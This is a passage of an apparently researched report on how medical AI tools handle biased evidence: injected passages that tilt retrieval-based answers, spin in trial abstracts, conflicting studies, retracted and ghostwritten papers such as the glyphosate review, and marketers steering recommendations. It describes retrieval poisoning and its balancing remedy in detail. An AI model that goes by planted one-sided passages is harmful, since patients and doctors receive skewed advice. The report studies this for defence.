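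Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, used the top five passages to answer the questions. A model from another company labelled each answer as in favor (+1), neutral (0) or against (−1), and the team averaged the labels. With no added passages, the average was +0.043, where zero means that answers in favor and against cancel out.

| Added passages as a share of a topic's arguments | Score when they were in favor | Score when they were against |
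|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

The answers shifted toward whichever side the added passages took, and they shifted further with each increase in the passages' share. When the team added no passages, answers in favor outnumbered answers against by 9 out of 210. At the highest share of supportive passages, the margin was 78 out of 209.

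Ranking made the imbalance worse. At that highest share, the added supportive arguments were 19% of a topic's arguments but about 35% of the passages the model received. Models from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Moonshot shifted in the same directions, with scores from +0.32 to +0.50 with supportive passages and from −0.10 to −0.42 with opposing ones. Google's model shifted least in both cases.

The instructions probably increased the effect. Yang and colleagues told the model to answer directly, to use only the retrieved documents and not to say that the documents were insufficient. A medical tool without these restrictions could instead report that the studies it found all came from one manufacturer. The added passages also varied less in length than human writing, and the team tested only one search model and only in English.

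### What balancing restored

Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy that doesn't try to identify the added passages. A small classifier labels the top 20 search results as for, against or neutral. The software then picks the two highest-ranked passages in favor, the two highest-ranked against and one neutral, searching down to the 50th result if the top 20 don't contain enough of each. The model is also warned that the documents may be unbalanced and told to weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

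To find out which part of the remedy did the work, the team tested the parts separately. These are the scores at the highest share of added passages:

| Remedy | Added passages in favor | Added passages against |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Warning only | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balanced passages only | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Both | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The warning alone did little, especially when the added passages argued the case against. Telling a model to be fair doesn't give it the arguments that the search left out. Balancing the passages accounted for most of the improvement, and combining it with the warning brought the scores close to zero. At the lowest share of added passages, the improvement was too small to distinguish clearly from chance.

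The remedy didn't seem to harm ordinary answers. When no passages had been added, accuracy ratings stayed about the same, and the rating for how well the answers covered the arguments rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5. The remedy was also fast. Sorting 20 passages on a graphics processor took about 1.5% of the time the model needed to write an answer.

Search engines can already avoid repetitive results by choosing passages that differ in content. When the added passages were against, this method let through 0.90 of them per question, compared with 0.99 for balancing, but the answers still leaned against, at −0.148. Passages can differ in content and still all support the same side. Wyeth's reviews covered the heart, the skin, memory and breast cancer, so this method would have counted them as varied.

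Balancing failed in some cases. For a question about electronic voting machines, the classifier marked two passages as opposed because they contained a lot of harsh language, but that language was about online voting, a rival system, and both passages supported the machines. The model therefore received four passages in favor, one neutral and none against. A classifier that responds to tone could make the same mistake with drug marketing. An article attacking raloxifene helps to sell a competing product, but the classifier could label it as criticism of osteoporosis drugs in general.

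### Would balancing work for medical evidence?

Yang and colleagues chose policy questions with no accepted answer because a score of zero is a sensible target for them. But many medical questions do have an accepted answer. Giving equal space to passages for and against the measles vaccine, for example, would move the model's answers away from the evidence. A medical version would need to weight each passage by the quality of the research behind it rather than balance the two sides.

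The bigger difficulty is that Yang and colleagues added documents, whereas selective publication keeps them out. Both change the mix of evidence a model receives, and the effect of missing documents can be large. In Turner's 2008 comparison, 48 of the 51 antidepressant trials published in journals looked positive. If a system picked five of those at random, all five would look positive about 73% of the time. If it picked five from the FDA's full list, where 38 of 74 trials were positive, all five would be positive about 3% of the time.

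Yang and colleagues' collections contained opposing arguments for the software to find. For antidepressants as a group, it might find the three trials that journals published as failures, which would bring the mix closer to the FDA's record. But if all of a drug's failed trials were unpublished, the software would have none to retrieve. It would then probably do what it did with the birth control question. The classifier found no neutral passage among the top 50 results, so the software filled the empty place with the next passage in the ranking, which was in favor. The answer was also in favor.

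## Can models recognise when a genuine study is misleading?

Balancing the passages that a model receives won't help if a passage misdescribes its own trial. Authors can do this without printing any false numbers. They may emphasise a subgroup or a secondary outcome, or write "as effective as" when the trial failed to show that the new drug was better. Researchers call this spin, meaning wording that makes a trial's results look more favourable than its data support. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) cites audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of the abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field.

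Spin is easier to detect than a missing trial because the figures that contradict it are often in the same abstract. Many models can detect spin when asked to look for it, but they are much worse at allowing for it when asked only whether the treatment works, which is what a doctor usually wants to know.

### How doctors respond to spin and sponsorship

Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, measured how far spin misleads specialists. They took published abstracts that had spin in the conclusion, all from cancer trials that had missed their primary outcome, and wrote a second version of each without the spin. They then randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract each. Clinicians who read a version with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10. The data were compatible with a difference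 of 0.07 to 1.35 points, so the effect could be very small. Those who read a version with spin also rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous and were more interested in seeing the full article, so some may have sensed a problem even though the wording influenced them.

These readers were unusually expert, and many had written trial reports. Patients and their carers were easier to mislead. Boutron's *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news stories* reports later experiments in which spin raised their ratings of benefit by 1.7 to 2.3 points.

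It is less clear how doctors respond to sponsorship. *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) found that doctors trusted rigorous trials more, as they should, but trusted company-funded trials less whatever their quality. The study asked 269 internists to judge trials of three invented drugs, and the researchers randomly varied whether each trial had high, medium or low rigor, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). The internists were also less willing to prescribe a drug if a company had paid for its trial, and had most confidence in trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health, NEJM Clinician reports. The researchers were concerned that doctors had marked down large, well-designed trials too. They wrote that a trial's rigor, "not its funding disclosure, should be a primary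 determinant of its credibility" (quoted in Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research*, 2012).

Two other experiments found no such effect. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave 354 French general practitioners real abstracts of company-funded trials, with or without a statement naming the funder. Naming the company raised the doctors' confidence by only 0.2 points out of 10. Naming both the company and the authors' own financial ties lowered confidence by 0.4 points compared with naming neither, which could easily be chance. The experiment was large enough to detect only a big effect. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* reports that Dutch psychiatrists' judgments of a made-up antipsychotic trial didn't depend on the funding disclosure either. One possible reason for the disagreement is that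 Kesselheim's internists knew the study was about funding, while the French doctors didn't.

Doctors are therefore an imperfect standard for judging models. Lundh and colleagues' review suggests that a good reader would trust a sponsor's data more than the sponsor's summary of it, and would take sponsorship into account without marking down every company trial by the same amount.

### Thirty trials described twice

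In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 22 models Boutron's 30 pairs of abstracts. The two versions in each pair differed in length by no more than 25 words. Labels such as "treatment A" replaced the drugs' names so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew about the drugs.

One pair described a trial comparing treatment A with comparator B in 400 women whose advanced breast cancer had progressed despite hormone treatment. The primary outcome was the time until the cancer progressed again. The hazard ratio (the rate of progression on A divided by the rate on B) was 0.92, and the data were compatible with anything from 0.74, a useful benefit, to 1.14, a modest harm. In each group, 17.5% of patients responded to treatment. The median times to progression, 5.4 months on A and 3.4 months on B, make A look clearly better when read alone.

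The trial's original conclusion was that treatment A was "at least as effective" as comparator B, with results "slightly favoring treatment A". The rewritten conclusion was that A was "not more effective". The rewrite also added two results that the original had left out. The time until treatment failed didn't differ significantly between the groups, and 35.4% of patients died on treatment A, compared with 33.5% on comparator B. The original conclusion isn't absurd, since an equally good alternative would be useful to patients. But failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two treatments are equally good, and these data don't rule out that A is somewhat worse.

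Yun and colleagues first defined spin for the models and asked whether each abstract contained it. The models averaged 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and a few gave the same answer for almost every abstract. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 97% right. Models trained further on medical text averaged 63%, no better than general models with downloadable weights.

Next, the team asked the models how beneficial the treatment would be, as Boutron had asked clinicians. On average, the models rated it 3.38 points higher when the abstract had spin, nearly five times the clinicians' shift. All but one of the 22 models shifted by more than 1.35 points, the top of the clinicians' range. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had spotted nearly all the spin, shifted by 2.50 points. That is closer to the shift among patients and carers reading news stories than to the shift among specialists, although the texts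 were different.

Some of the shift may be legitimate, because the two versions didn't always report the same results and a careful reader could reasonably score them slightly differently. The size of the shift also doesn't show which version a model scored wrongly. The spin may have swayed its score, or the blunt words "not more effective" may have had too strong an effect. In either case, the model relied too much on the authors' wording and too little on the numbers, which described the same trial.

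The models also kept the spin when they rewrote the abstracts in language a ten-year-old could follow. In one trial of a treatment for childhood leukaemia, about the same share of children survived with and without it. A small Google model given the abstract with spin wrote that girls did better than boys on the treatment and that using it "was a good thing for survival". When given the version without spin, it wrote that the treatment wasn't better than the regular medicine. Three models then rated all the summaries and gave treatments 2.47 to 4.32 points more when the original abstract had spin. These graders were also susceptible to spin, and no human readers took part, so the figures are rough. Still, a parent would get different ideas about the same drug from the two leukaemia summaries.

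### Asking the model to check first

Yun and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the shift, and in each they told the model to be more sceptical of abstracts with spin. In the first, they also gave the model the correct label for each abstract. In the second, they gave it the label it had produced itself when asked earlier. In the third, the model decided whether the abstract contained spin and then rated the treatment in the same answer. The table shows how many points higher the models rated a treatment when its abstract had spin.

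| Model | No help | Given its own label | Given the correct label | Checks, then rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 22 | 3.38 | 2.59 | 1.94 | 1.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.63 | 1.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 3.13 | 1.93 | 1.27 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.50 | 1.23 | 1.07 | 0.10 |
| Med42 70B (medical) | 4.83 | 4.50 | 3.70 | 3.60 |

On average, having the models check for spin first worked better than giving them the correct label. So besides missing some spin, the models failed to use what they could notice until the task made them do it. For example, GPT-4o Mini rated a new aid to cervical examination 7 out of 10 from the trial abstract with spin and 3 from the plain one. When it checked for spin first, its ratings were 4 and 2.

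The method is less reliable than the averages suggest. One small medical model, AlpaCare, overcorrected, rating treatments 1.29 points lower when their abstracts had spin. Checking also helped models that were poor at detecting spin, so part of the improvement may have come from models giving lower ratings in general, which leaves less room for a difference between abstracts with and without spin.

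The team then repeated the tests on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using GPT-4o to write the versions without spin. Detection fell to 60%. The shift was smaller, at 1.99 points, perhaps because GPT-4o removed less of the spin than Boutron's experts had. Giving models the correct label cut the shift to 1.05 points, but giving them their own label made no difference (2.00). Checking first helped, though less than it had with the cancer trials.

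The company running a medical tool could use hidden instructions to tell the model to check each study for spin before answering, so doctors could benefit without knowing about the check. The company would need to test this on its own documents, because a model that can't recognise the spin in them can do little to correct for it.

### Can newer models find the main result?

All 22 models are now out of date, and no published study appears to have repeated the benefit ratings on current ones. Yun's prompts also told models to give a score with no explanation, whereas many newer models reason at length before they answer and might check for spin without being told to. Researchers have tested more recent models on the simpler task of judging whether a trial met its primary outcome.

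*Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026) describes a spin detector based on whether models think a trial succeeded. The models judged 250 cancer trials from seven leading journals, using either the abstract's conclusion alone or the whole abstract. If a model thought a failed trial had succeeded when it saw only the conclusion, but not when it saw the whole abstract, the conclusion was probably misleading.

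OpenAI's o1 made this mistake with ten trials. Six of their conclusions didn't mention the primary outcome. Another reported an improvement in a subgroup, and one mixed primary and secondary outcomes without identifying them. The last two were clear about which treatment did better, but o1 didn't recognise it as the older one. The team also checked ten failed trials that o1 had read correctly, and found only one conclusion that omitted the overall primary result.

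The detector flagged eight suspicious conclusions among 104 failed trials, a far lower rate than human auditors usually find. Leading cancer journals may print less spin, but the detector probably also misses a lot. It can only flag a conclusion that misleads the model, so a model that is harder to mislead would flag fewer.

Newer models read abstracts accurately. Windisch (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, gave the same 250 trials to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5. With the title and abstract, the models were right about the primary outcome 96% to 97% of the time. Windisch then edited the abstracts so that successful trials appeared to have failed and vice versa. The models' answers matched the false text 96% to 99% of the time. With only the article's identification number, they were right 63% to 67%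 of the time, little better than always guessing success (58%). So they were mostly reading the text rather than remembering the trial.

That is good news about spin, because a model that can find the main result in an abstract has the information it needs to discount a flattering conclusion. But Windisch's question directed the models to the primary outcome. A doctor who asks whether a drug helps may get an answer based on the authors' conclusion instead. The edited abstracts also show that accurate reading offers no protection when the abstract itself is wrong.

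Switched outcomes are an example of this. Ajdovec and colleagues tested small open models on one step in catching them, deciding whether a reported outcome is the same as the declared primary one. "Glycaemic control" counts as a match for a standard blood sugar test, but "pain" doesn't match "pain severity and knee range of motion" because the knee result is missing. Three models voting together were right 90% of the time, although an older type of language model trained for this task did better. About one in ten of the models' explanations contained invented material.

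The pairs of declared and reported outcomes came from published articles. In the gabapentin trials, the company had often changed the primary outcome before publication, so the two outcomes in an article could match exactly. A model would have to compare the article with the protocol or registry entry to detect the change.

### Weak studies and conflicting ones

A study can also mislead without any spin, because it is too small or has lost too much data to support a firm answer. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recognise such studies. Its benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions based on 100 Cochrane reviews. For each question, a model receives the studies the reviewers used and must answer whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with a treatment, or whether the effect was uncertain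 or the data insufficient.

The best of 24 models, DeepSeek V3, agreed with the reviewers on 62.4% of questions. Accuracy rose steadily with the certainty the reviewers had assigned to the evidence using GRADE. The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower", and worst when it was "uncertain effect", an answer they rarely chose. Further training on medical text didn't improve accuracy and usually reduced it.

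All 24 models got one question about COVID-19 in schools wrong. The trial had compared keeping contacts of an infected person home for ten days with letting them attend as long as their daily tests were negative. The question was whether the choice of policy changed the rate of positive laboratory tests. Cochrane's reviewers called the effect uncertain, because many staff test results were missing and the range of possible effects was wide. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" and didn't mention the missing data, though it had the full article. It also supported its answer with the figure for infections with symptoms, when the question was about all infections.

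DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of questions correctly when every study, read alone, supported the reviewers' answer, and 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models accept studies uncritically. The comparison is partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 also judged which answer each study supported. The school example shows the same problem and doesn't depend on this comparison.

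Telling the models to judge the quality of studies didn't solve the problem. In a second version of the test, each model had to act as a Cochrane author, summarise each study's design and grade its evidence using a table, then answer from the summaries. This helped the five weakest models but hurt several of the strongest, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%. The table may have been partly to blame, because it ranked evidence mainly by type of study, with randomised trials near the top, and the school study was a randomised trial with faults unrelated to its type. The summaries could also have left out details that the models needed.

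A benchmark from November 2026 suggests that newer models can make the opposite mistake. For *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 3,602 questions, each with two to four research abstracts. In 780 of them, the abstracts truly disagreed, and expert reviewers had picked the better-supported conclusion. Eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, agreed with the experts on only 4% to 34% of these, even after the researchers told them that the studies conflicted and asked them to choose a side. In 69% of the failures, the model did not settle on any main conclusion. When a randomised trial contradicted preliminary evidence, models often mentioned the trial only as a limitation.

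Hedging can be reasonable. Many of the questions were about laboratory biology, such as whether one hormone raises or lowers another in rats, and a cautious scientist might also decline to choose. The strongest models often did choose, but they picked a different conclusion that one of the abstracts supported. The team ran GPT-6.1 Terra with its reasoning switched off and Gemini with very little reasoning, so both could probably do better with more.

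Models were too sure in one benchmark and too hesitant in the other, and the same tendency could explain both results. A model that takes every abstract at face value, without judging which studies deserve more trust, will repeat the conclusion of a single weak study and will list both sides when two studies disagree.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) measured that skill more directly. It showed Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both with reasoning switched on, up to 16 experimental results and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. The hypotheses were about genes and cancer cells rather than treatments for patients, and half were true.

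Each model would rate a true hypothesis as likelier than a false one about three times in four, but the probabilities themselves were inaccurate. Igoe and colleagues scored them by averaging the squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and neither model did significantly better. The models' estimates were generally too low and changed too much after each new result.

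Training helped a great deal. The team rewarded a much smaller open model for accurate probabilities, and all three versions they trained beat 0.25, with the best scoring 0.177. When they trained the best version without one type of data, it still gave sensible probabilities overall but lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones in the missing field. Training a model to weigh clinical trials would therefore probably need clinical examples whose right answers don't come from the journals alone. The FDA's reviews of antidepressants could supply some.

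### Would a model discount a company's trial?

No published study appears to have given models the same trial with only the funding statement changed. *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025) covers whether a trial's authors declare their source of funding, but not how a reader should interpret it. Igoe and colleagues say their method could be used to study conflicts of interest.

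The nearest evidence is from outside medicine. AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed* describes work by Germani and Spitale, who found that models' ratings of a text became biased once its source was revealed. The article advises users to ask the same question with and without the source, and to treat any change in the answer as a warning. For company-funded trials, though, some change may be justified, because sponsorship is relevant to how far to trust a conclusion.

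Kesselheim's experiment would be easy to adapt. A researcher could write abstracts for invented drugs, so that a model couldn't recall the real trials, and vary each trial's rigor and funding. The researcher should also vary whether the conclusion fits the results. A model that marked down every company trial equally would repeat the internists' mistake, and one that ignored funding would miss useful information. The best response would be to mark down conclusions that go beyond the data, whoever paid for the trial, and to suggest checking the trial registry when the sponsor sells the drug.

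Even a model that responded perfectly to information about funding would often not have it. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues noted in 2014 that fewer than 20% of trial abstracts in leading journals named the funder, so a system that retrieves only abstracts would usually have to get that information elsewhere.

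## Do models stop relying on a paper once it is retracted?

A retraction notice, like a funding statement, is often missing from the text a model receives. The notice is a separate document that journals often publish years after the paper. Without search, models fail to recognise most retracted papers, including famous ones. Tools that can search do better, but in 2025 tests they still often repeated retracted findings without a warning.

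### Where a retracted claim survives

When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice explaining why and normally leaves the paper online, marked as retracted. Databases such as PubMed then add the label to the paper's entry. Retraction Watch, a news site, keeps a database that had more than 65,000 retractions in June 2026. Software can query the database through Crossref, which registers papers' permanent identifiers.

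A retraction notice doesn't change existing copies of the paper. A PDF on a doctor's laptop stays unmarked, and so does a page that a web crawler collected before the retraction. Articles that repeat the paper's claim usually stay unchanged too.

Researchers also keep citing the retracted paper itself. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes an analysis of 172 papers that one nutrition researcher published on clinical trials. Journals had retracted 23 of them and put some other notice on 79. Citations followed much the same pattern whether or not a paper had a notice, peaking about four to five years after publication. The notices came after five years on average, when many other authors had already built on the trials. Another researcher doubted that one author's papers can represent the whole literature, although these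 appeared in 65 journals.

Wikipedia's editors often take years to correct citations of retracted papers, although they can correct a page immediately. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 1,181 such citations in the English edition. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction, and another 20.1% afterwards without warning readers. These citations went uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years. Editors corrected them sooner when a bot had flagged the retraction, and later when the paper had many academic citations.

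Shi and colleagues didn't count a flag in the reference list as a correction, because many readers never look there. Retrieval software could also miss the flag if it ends up in a different passage from the claim.

### Glyphosate: eight years from exposure to retraction

In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a safety review of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate. The named authors were Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. They concluded that under expected conditions of use, Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans".

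Monsanto's internal emails became public in 2017, during a lawsuit over cancer. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) quotes an email in which an employee suggested a cheap way to produce a new paper. Monsanto would write it, and outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way. Wyeth had used much the same method for its hormone articles.

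Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says the acknowledgements properly described Monsanto's role. The acknowledgements thank Monsanto's scientists for "scientific support", but a reader couldn't tell from that phrase who wrote the text, just as they couldn't from "editorial assistance" in the Study 329 article. Williams's college said in 2017 that it had found no evidence that he broke its rule against ghostwriting.

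In 2025 Alexander Kaurov, a researcher in New Zealand, and the historian of science Naomi Oreskes traced how people had used the review since. They describe their findings in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate*. The review was among the 0.1% most cited papers on glyphosate, and the vast majority of authors who cited it didn't mention its questionable origins. Public health agencies, including the CDC and Health New Zealand, cited it without caveats even after 2017.

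Three English Wikipedia articles still cited the paper in December 2024. Some editors had tried to remove it or add a caution, but others generally reversed the changes. According to e_mln_e and Bayer (2025) in *Is Wikipedia a merchant of (non-)doubt for glyphosate?*, the editors who reversed them argued that court emails can be cherry-picked and that no later review had faulted the paper's methods. (This Bayer is a writer for Wikipedia's research newsletter, not the company.) The newsletter's reviewer defends the rule those editors relied on, because without it people could add unfounded controversies to pages about other health topics.

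That is a good reason for the rule, but here the rule left Wikipedia's editors waiting for the journal to act. The journal's co-editor, Martin van den Berg, says he received no complaint until Kaurov and Oreskes wrote in July 2025. He investigated within a month and published a retraction notice in November. His main reasons were that unnamed Monsanto employees had apparently contributed to the writing and that the authors relied on unpublished Monsanto studies when other studies existed. The review had 614 citations by then.

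The retraction concerns the paper's integrity and does not settle whether glyphosate is safe. The toxicologist Ian Shaw points out in Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years* that the journal retracted the paper because of a conflict of interest, not a scientific error. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015, while regulators in the US and Europe have judged it unlikely to cause cancer.

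Those regulators say their conclusions rest on other evidence. According to e_mln_e and Bayer, the European Food Safety Authority said its experts had relied mainly on the original studies and raw data, and that proof of ghostwriting would not change its assessment. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) reports that a spokesman for the US Environmental Protection Agency said the agency had reviewed more than 6,000 studies and would not use the retracted article in its next assessment.

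In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues call on the journal to reverse the retraction, arguing that nobody has shown the science to be weak. Van den Berg has refused. According to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026), another publisher is investigating two later glyphosate reviews, whose authors stand by them and deny ghostwriting.

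A model trained on public text has to depend more on reviews like the 2000 one than a regulator with the raw data does. Oliver Jones, a chemist quoted by the Science Media Centre, notes that much of the safety data is in companies' submissions to regulators rather than in journals. Kaurov and Oreskes mention that many developers train models on Wikipedia, but they didn't test whether any model had learned the review's conclusion.

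### What models remember

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three downloadable models that couldn't look anything up. For each of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online, Thelwall gave the models the title and abstract and asked whether the journal had retracted the paper. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended, so this was close to a best case for the models to know about the retractions.

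OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18%), Google's Gemma 3 recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 recognised 19 (12%). All three missed the same 125 papers. When a model recognised a retraction and gave a detailed explanation, the explanation was usually wrong.

Thelwall also tested the models on 34,070 papers that journals had not retracted. Given the full text, they wrongly reported a retraction 55 times in about 49,000 usable answers, or 0.11%. Nearly half of the replies to the full texts were unusable. Given only the title and abstract, the models wrongly reported a retraction 28 times. They answered "no" to almost everything, so few false alarms are to be expected. Even these few would matter, because retractions are rare. Suppose that journals have retracted one paper in 500, and that a model recognises 15% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of 100,000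 papers, it would correctly flag 30 and wrongly flag about 100.

False alarms are much more common when an author is notorious. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots on 132 papers. These included 50 retracted and 50 unretracted papers by Joachim Boldt, who has the most retractions of any researcher in Retraction Watch's ranking. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of his retracted papers and wrongly flagged almost 18% of his unretracted ones. The false alarm rate was about 4.5% for papers by other people called J. Boldt. The chatbots had apparently learned to associate Boldt with retractions but could not reliably tell which of his papers had been retracted.

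In both tests the researchers asked directly about retraction, which a doctor looking up a treatment probably wouldn't do. In 2025 Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT 30 times to evaluate each of 217 papers that journals had retracted or critics had publicly questioned. None of its 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or concerns.

### What happens when a tool can search

A tool with access to the web or a database can find a retraction notice if it searches for one. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. The researchers chose 15 retracted papers, including the ten most cited retracted papers; 13 of the 15 were medical. For each paper, they asked the tools for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it had been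 retracted and why.

| Tool | All five answers correct (of 15 papers) | Paper included in overview or list without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three, which are products for researchers, did worst. The team suspects that several of them search databases that their operators don't regularly update. The scoring was strict on the question about retraction, where "heavily criticized" counted as a wrong answer, but lenient on overviews, where a tool passed if it never mentioned the paper.

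Labenbacher and colleagues tested OpenEvidence separately and report that it did well on topic overviews but handled only 2 of 13 papers correctly on all five questions. The overview result is somewhat reassuring, because overviews are closer to what most clinicians ask for. But a doctor who asked about a particular paper would get less reliable answers.

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, tested that second situation with 93 retracted stem-cell papers. They asked three models which study had reached each paper's conclusion. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and recognised the retraction in 46. Grok 3 based 69 on them and recognised the retraction in 32. DeepSeek based only one answer on a retracted paper, but it invented references in 82. None of the models wrongly flagged any of 20 unretracted papers as retracted.

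Search tools also differ widely in how many retracted papers they use. An excerpt from MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), republished by beSpacific, reports a test with questions based on 21 retracted papers. Elicit referenced 5 of them, Perplexity 11 and Ai2 ScholarQA 17. All these tests are more than a year old, and newer versions of the tools may do better.

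### Checking before the model answers

A live check is simple in principle. After the search, software looks up each document's identifier in Retraction Watch's database, then removes any that have been retracted or attaches a warning to them before the model writes its answer. The model needs no retraining, so the check can catch a retraction on the day the database records it. *Retracted articles cited in Wikipedia* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which a citation template highlights retracted papers and a volunteer uses the database to label thousands of articles.

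Operators also have to decide how to handle a paper they identify as retracted. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, Tay suspects that some tools only lower retracted papers in the ranking. One such paper still surfaced easily in his tests, perhaps because its 40 or more citations offset the penalty. Scopus AI and Web of Science Research Assistant exclude retracted papers.

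When someone asks a medical tool about a treatment, the safer default is to exclude retracted papers. If someone asks about a retracted paper by name, the tool should show it with a warning and the journal's reason. The reason matters because a retracted paper's finding may still hold. One of the 15 papers in Labenbacher's test was a 2013 trial of the Mediterranean diet, which its authors retracted in 2018 over faulty randomisation and republished with a similar result. In the glyphosate case, a reader who saw only the word "retracted" could think the journal had found the weedkiller dangerous.

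Live checks miss some copies of retracted papers. Tay notes that users can upload their own PDFs, and a file saved before the retraction may not be marked as retracted. Checks also miss documents that repeat a retracted paper's claims. Health New Zealand's 2024 guidelines on exposure to farm chemicals cite the glyphosate review as evidence of low acute toxicity, and nobody has retracted the guidelines. Software could check each document's references, but a match wouldn't show how much the document depends on the retracted paper. Other toxicity data might support the guidelines' statement, for example.

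A live check also doesn't remove what the model learned from the paper in training, and a developer can't simply delete it. Labenbacher and colleagues therefore recommend checking answers after the model has written them. This works when the answer has references, but if the model repeats a retracted finding without citing a source, the software has no identifier to look up.

Developers could at least measure the problem. Chauhan proposes that evaluations of AI research systems should include how they handle retracted papers.

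### Papers that nobody has retracted

A live check for retractions can flag a paper only after the journal has retracted it. It would have passed the glyphosate review for 25 years, including the eight years after Monsanto's emails became public. It would still pass the article on Study 329, which has not been retracted, unless it also covered expressions of concern.

Some researchers are training models to flag suspect papers before they are retracted. In *Pub-Guard-LLM*, Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) collected 12,192 biomedical articles from PubMed, about a quarter of them retracted. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to identify the retracted ones from the title, the abstract, and author, institution and journal details. It averaged an F1 score of 76.2 out of 100, a measure that falls with both missed papers and false alarms. Simpler classifiers trained on the same articles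 scored between 64.6 and 66.9, and models without this training scored between 16.9 and 48.5. The last comparison is weak because a program that flagged every article would have scored about 47. In ordinary use, where retracted papers are far rarer, a larger share of the trained model's flags would be false.

Untrained models are unlikely to do this by reading more closely. When Thelwall asked his three models whether published papers contained clear errors in their methods, they reported errors in 58% to nearly 100% of the papers, depending on the model and journal. He checked 30 of the papers and found only two plausible complaints, both too complex for him to be sure about.

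Chen's system also rates the reputation of authors by how often others cite their work, and rates institutions and journals in similar ways. These ratings improved its predictions, but they can count against an honest researcher at a little-known university. They are also a poor defence against ghostwriting, because a company that wants doctors to believe a paper has a strong reason to recruit respected authors.

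John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of research, told AFP he was sure many ghostwritten papers remain in the literature, but said they are "very difficult to unearth" without going deep into litigation. In both the Wyeth and Monsanto cases, the decisive evidence was in company correspondence, so no detector could have found it by examining the articles.

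## Can advertisers and marketers steer what medical AI recommends?

Wyeth and Monsanto needed academics to get their messages into journals. A company that wants an AI system to favor its drug has more direct options. It can buy an advertisement that appears beside the answer but isn't part of the model's input. It can get promotional text into that input, either in the operator's hidden instructions or next to the user's question. Or it can publish material on the open web and hope that the system retrieves it.

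Experiments show that promotional text can change which drug a model picks, at least when several drugs are reasonable choices. So far nobody has shown that a health chatbot in public use systematically favors whoever pays.

### Advertisements beside the answer

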